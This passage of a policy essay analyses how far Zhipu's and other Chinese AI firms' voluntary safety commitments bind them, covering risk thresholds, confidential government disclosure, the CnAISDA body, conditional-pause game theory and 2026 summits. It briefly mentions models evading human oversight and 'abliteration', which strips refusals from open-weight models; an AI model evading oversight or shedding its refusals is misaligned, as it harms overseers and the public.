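Zhipu was the only one of the sixteen original signatories whose home government did not sign the ministerial statement the next day. The American, Canadian, French, South Korean and Emirati governments all signed it. MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the commitments later, are in the same position as Zhipu.

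Under Paragraph I, companies should consider evaluations by their home governments, among others. Tanner and colleagues note that the US government's CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Seoul list covers all five developers.

For Zhipu, the nearest equivalents are the tests for China's filing process, which mostly concern content, and CAICT's voluntary tests, most of whose results are anonymous. Zhipu could also consider American and British institutes' tests of its models, since the institutes are independent of the company, but they tested GLM-5.2 only after its release.

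Paragraph II calls for government input on thresholds "as appropriate". The ministerial statement was supposed to help with this. The UK government presented it as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to be discussed before the Paris summit. A French company could therefore expect its government to have discussed its position with 26 other governments, while Zhipu would get only China's own view.

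That view might be sensible. China's official guidance already lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, and Zhipu could also consult the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published red lines. But the Seoul text doesn't define "severe risks", so officials could also propose a threshold for politically destabilising content. Zhipu could adopt it and truthfully say it had consulted its home government. Foreign readers would notice only if Zhipu published the threshold.

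Zhipu has probably missed little useful advice as a result of China not signing, because the governments that did sign have made little visible progress. In November 2026 several of them signed a new French-led declaration, the Paris Call, which still has no shared risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Paragraph II also says that thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which the home government is party. China's missing signature therefore matters less than it seems to, at least for weapons, because China is a party to both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the ministers referred to. A Zhipu threshold that allowed help with nerve agents would be as hard to defend as an American company's.

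No comparable treaty covers cyberattacks by AI or models that escape human control. The ministerial statement lists evading human oversight as a possible severe risk. If the statement counts as a "relevant international agreement", OpenAI's thresholds should take that risk into account, but Zhipu's need not, because China did not join it. China did join the Bletchley Declaration, but that is too general for a company to derive a threshold from it. Singer also mentions an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but this would rarely apply to a company that makes chatbots.

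The clause on confidential information, in paragraph VII, is the most awkward. It asks companies to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details they can't publish. Suppose Zhipu finds that an unreleased model can break into foreign power grids. Zhipu could comply by telling only the Chinese government, without warning the grids' owners.

The clause works the same way on the American side. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give their government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, is one of the agencies in charge, along with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Chinese government has as much reason to worry about what the NSA learns from OpenAI as the US government does about what Chinese agencies learn from Zhipu.

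The Seoul text doesn't require either government to pass on a warning, and it doesn't restrict what they do with the information. Governments that were already working together on thresholds might share some of it anyway. China is outside that group, so the most important facts about a Chinese model may not reach other governments even if Zhipu fully complies with the clause. Zhipu says it would notify a regulator about such a model, but that regulator is presumably Chinese, so the notice would protect people elsewhere only if Chinese officials acted on it or shared it.

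### What a company cannot promise

A company can give inspectors access to its own offices but not to its rivals' data centres. In theory it could sign a contract requiring it to pay if it broke a promise, though no Seoul signatory has done so under the commitments. Without such a contract, customers or a state have to enforce the promise.

Customers may have more influence than they did in 2024. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that text and general-assistant services earn Chinese laboratories little at home, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Foreign buyers could refuse to pay for Zhipu's service unless it publishes a safety framework, and they wouldn't need Beijing's consent. But people who download the weights and run the model themselves don't have this leverage, because they pay Zhipu nothing.

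A state can also regulate companies that never volunteered. If Zhipu had stopped developing a dangerous model, Moonshot, which signed neither text, could have kept developing one without breaking any promise. A Chinese law would cover both companies, as well as state-backed institutes that build models and signed neither text.

A government's signature doesn't automatically bring inspections or penalties. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which provides for neither. The Seoul ministerial statement, which China didn't sign, only promised further work on thresholds. In 2024, a Chinese commitment to halt a dangerous model could come only from a company. That is the best reason to have asked Zhipu for one, and it would still be a good reason if the Chinese government had signed the ministerial statement.

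Some evidence suggests that companies are also easier to interest in safety than governments are. Before the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Those groups included academics and charities as well as companies, so the result only weakly supports talking to companies.

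### Are these really company promises?

One objection to this comparison is that a Chinese company's promise is already partly the Chinese state's. The industry ministry guides the AIIA, and two of the domestic pledge's signatories are state-owned telecoms operators. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned too, and that its valuation depends on the expectation of long-term state support.

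If that is right, foreigners gained more from Zhipu's signature at Seoul than it seemed, because a company that depends on official goodwill would hardly have joined a British and South Korean initiative if it expected Beijing to object. But tolerating the signature is much weaker than endorsing the commitments. No Chinese ministry has promised to make Zhipu keep them, and Beijing can disown them at any time.

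Whether state influence makes a promise stronger depends on what the state wants. Chinese officials want companies to protect data, test their models and avoid embarrassing incidents, so their influence probably strengthens those parts of the domestic pledge. But the Seoul promise to stop when a model crosses a threshold has an effect of its own only when the state has no strong view. If Zhipu's best model crossed a threshold just as the ministry wanted it in factories, the company might not feel free to withhold it. If the authorities wanted the model kept private, they could arrange that without any promise from Zhipu.

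A company can still make some safety decisions for itself even when its government could overrule it, and this may well be the usual situation at the moment. Nothing in the accounts of Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that an official ordered it, and DeepSeek presented its risk policy as its own.

American companies aren't fully independent of their government either. Tanner and colleagues note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders the US government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. An American developer that refused to supply a model on safety grounds could therefore lose business, but it could also sue the government or complain in the press, which would be much riskier for a Chinese company. So state ties make the Chinese companies' promises on routine security somewhat more believable and their promise to stop less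 believable.

### CnAISDA, an official channel with few resources

Since February 2025, foreigners who want to discuss these issues with China have had an official contact, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched at a side event of the Paris summit, and its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues based their study of it on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

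CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues think this design let the government avoid choosing among several organisations that wanted to be China's safety institute. The people involved are well connected. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public spokesperson.

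CnAISDA has far fewer resources than the British institute, which started with £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff. In 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and it used Tsinghua's phone number and address. It didn't test models itself, although some of its members did.

CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful state planning body, confirmed this in public. That support makes CnAISDA official enough to carry messages but gives it no power over Zhipu. A foreign diplomat who asked CnAISDA why Zhipu had published no framework would be relying on its members' influence.

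The document that CnAISDA presented at its launch goes further than the domestic pledge. It calls for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, and the English version also calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may threaten humanity. The Chinese version has only 进行预警 ("give early warning"), with no word for a threshold. Similarly, the organisation's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Foreign readers may therefore get a slightly stronger impression of Chinese support for thresholds than Chinese readers would.

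Foreign institutes will also run into disagreement when they use CnAISDA, for example if they ask for limits on open weights. In an article about the launch, Fu defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find even if it also makes misuse easier. Zhipu and 01.AI would presumably agree.

CnAISDA is still worth having because it provides a group of Chinese experts whose job is to talk to foreigners about severe risks, which the Seoul commitments do not. A government that wants to discuss thresholds can send its scientists to meet Yao and Xue without waiting for a treaty. But an agreement with them is not an agreement with the Chinese state or a promise from any Chinese company.

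### What would a conditional pause need?

Promises by Chinese companies became potentially more valuable in 2026 because some American developers began to say they would slow down if others did. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

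In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner". Because this is a prediction, it is weaker than the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped earlier in the year. Anthropic also said that a real pause would need companies in several countries, above all the US and China, to stop together.

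In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped with the wording and that pacing development was "in everyone's interest".

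Anthropic's offer implies that the situation is easier to solve than a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company might value racing alone at 4, a pause by everyone at 3, a race by everyone at 1, and pausing alone at 0 (the numbers are invented). It does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so proof that they had paused wouldn't persuade it to join them. Only a penalty for racing or a reward for pausing would change the outcome.

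Now suppose the company values racing alone at only 2, because it fears the technology even when it is ahead. If p is the chance that its rivals pause, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so the company does better by pausing when p is greater than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In this game, reliable information about rivals could be enough to get the company to pause, which is why the word "verifiable" matters so much in Anthropic's offer. But outsiders can't be sure that the company's real preferences match what it wrote.

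The domestic pledge doesn't require companies to stop development. The Seoul commitments do in some cases, but a rival's pause isn't one of them. Neither text requires a company to tell anyone when it starts or stops training a model.

Outside testing can't verify a pause either. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it, but a pause concerns models that nobody outside the company has seen. When Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, outsiders could confirm that the weights weren't online, but not whether Zhipu was training the next model. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Adler was discussing American companies, but his criticism also applies to Zhipu's delay.

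It is also unclear which companies would have to pause. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, and Anthropic's offer doesn't specify whether that counts as "near". If a pause lasted a year and a Chinese company six months behind ignored it, the company could in principle catch up and move ahead, though it might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. An American company would therefore want Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba to join any deal, and none of them has signed the Seoul commitments.

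Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, went further than any of the company's documents when he signed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. His signature suggests that at least one Chinese developer might welcome a reciprocal deal. But the statement calls for a ban, and signing it doesn't oblige Zhipu to do anything unless there is one. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories tend to think of artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work" rather than something godlike, so a chief executive could sincerely oppose superintelligence and see no conflict with the company's current plans.

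Chinese companies' commitments don't seem to have reassured American officials. A US Treasury official said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If this is what American officials believe, a credible Chinese promise could matter a great deal, because it would remove one of their main reasons for not slowing down. A promise from Zhipu alone wouldn't do that, because the official was talking about China as a whole.

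The heads of two American companies also want governments to provide what company commitments lack. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that countries should start with narrow agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess each other's frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do.

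Agreements between companies could face legal obstacles even within the US. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, already discourages American laboratories from working together on safety. A joint decision to stop making a better product would worry their lawyers. Governments could also solve that problem by giving safety agreements clear legal protection.

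### The summits and calls of 2026

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. No Chinese company joined the Seoul commitments there, and the official list of signatories hasn't changed since February 2025.

China has meanwhile been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. At the next conference, a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as its provisional home. Tanner and colleagues see this as a sign that China wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI. The US has a coalition too, and in June it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach.

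The signatories of the Shanghai agreement are countries, so a company like Zhipu has no obvious way to join. Chinese companies could attend the conference, but its main published results don't bind them. The state planning commission released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including security governance. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a separate plan, which the industry ministry helped guide, that calls on countries to prevent and control risks according to their level. The report names no company that accepted this plan.

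CAICT tried a more practical kind of cooperation that month at a UN summit on AI in Geneva, where it launched an initiative for organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. Foreign institutes that joined might learn more about how CAICT tests Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models, although CAICT would probably have to stop hiding the models' names.

In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). China also called for stronger global governance that month, but it wanted the UN to lead. It argued that no country or company could solve the problem alone (Free Press Journal, *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework*). China usually prefers to work through the UN, which may be one reason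 for Chinese officials to be wary of lists of companies that a few Western governments draw up.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the closest successor to the Seoul commitments. Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six governments and ten companies were on the first list, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes as open to new endorsements. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK added, and nine companies, with Japan's Sakana AI no longer included.

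Neither list includes China or a Chinese company. The organisers may not have invited any Chinese companies, or the companies may have declined. The US also didn't sign, though its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed without their government, as Zhipu had signed without the Chinese government in Seoul.

The developers who signed promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which the Seoul text never explicitly required. They also acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but want to keep the benefits of open weights. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models, accepted that wording, so Zhipu probably could have too.

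The Paris Call supports Singer's idea of scaffolding in one respect. It lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, so governments did build on a text for companies. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which a conditional pause would need. But the two countries whose companies matter most are missing, and the text again leaves standards to "competent national authorities", so Chinese authorities would oversee Zhipu if it signed.

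The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI safety directly, separately from the companies' commitments. After visiting Beijing in the spring, Donald Trump said they had discussed cooperating on it, according to TRT World. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned the next exchange for November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

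Their short announcements don't mention the Seoul commitments, so there is little sign that the companies' promises led to this agreement. The channel could still make those promises more useful, because if Zhipu told the Chinese government about a dangerous model, as paragraph VII suggests, officials would now have an agreed way to warn the Americans. But the announcements don't define an "incident", so a dangerous ability that Zhipu discovers before anything goes wrong might not count as one.
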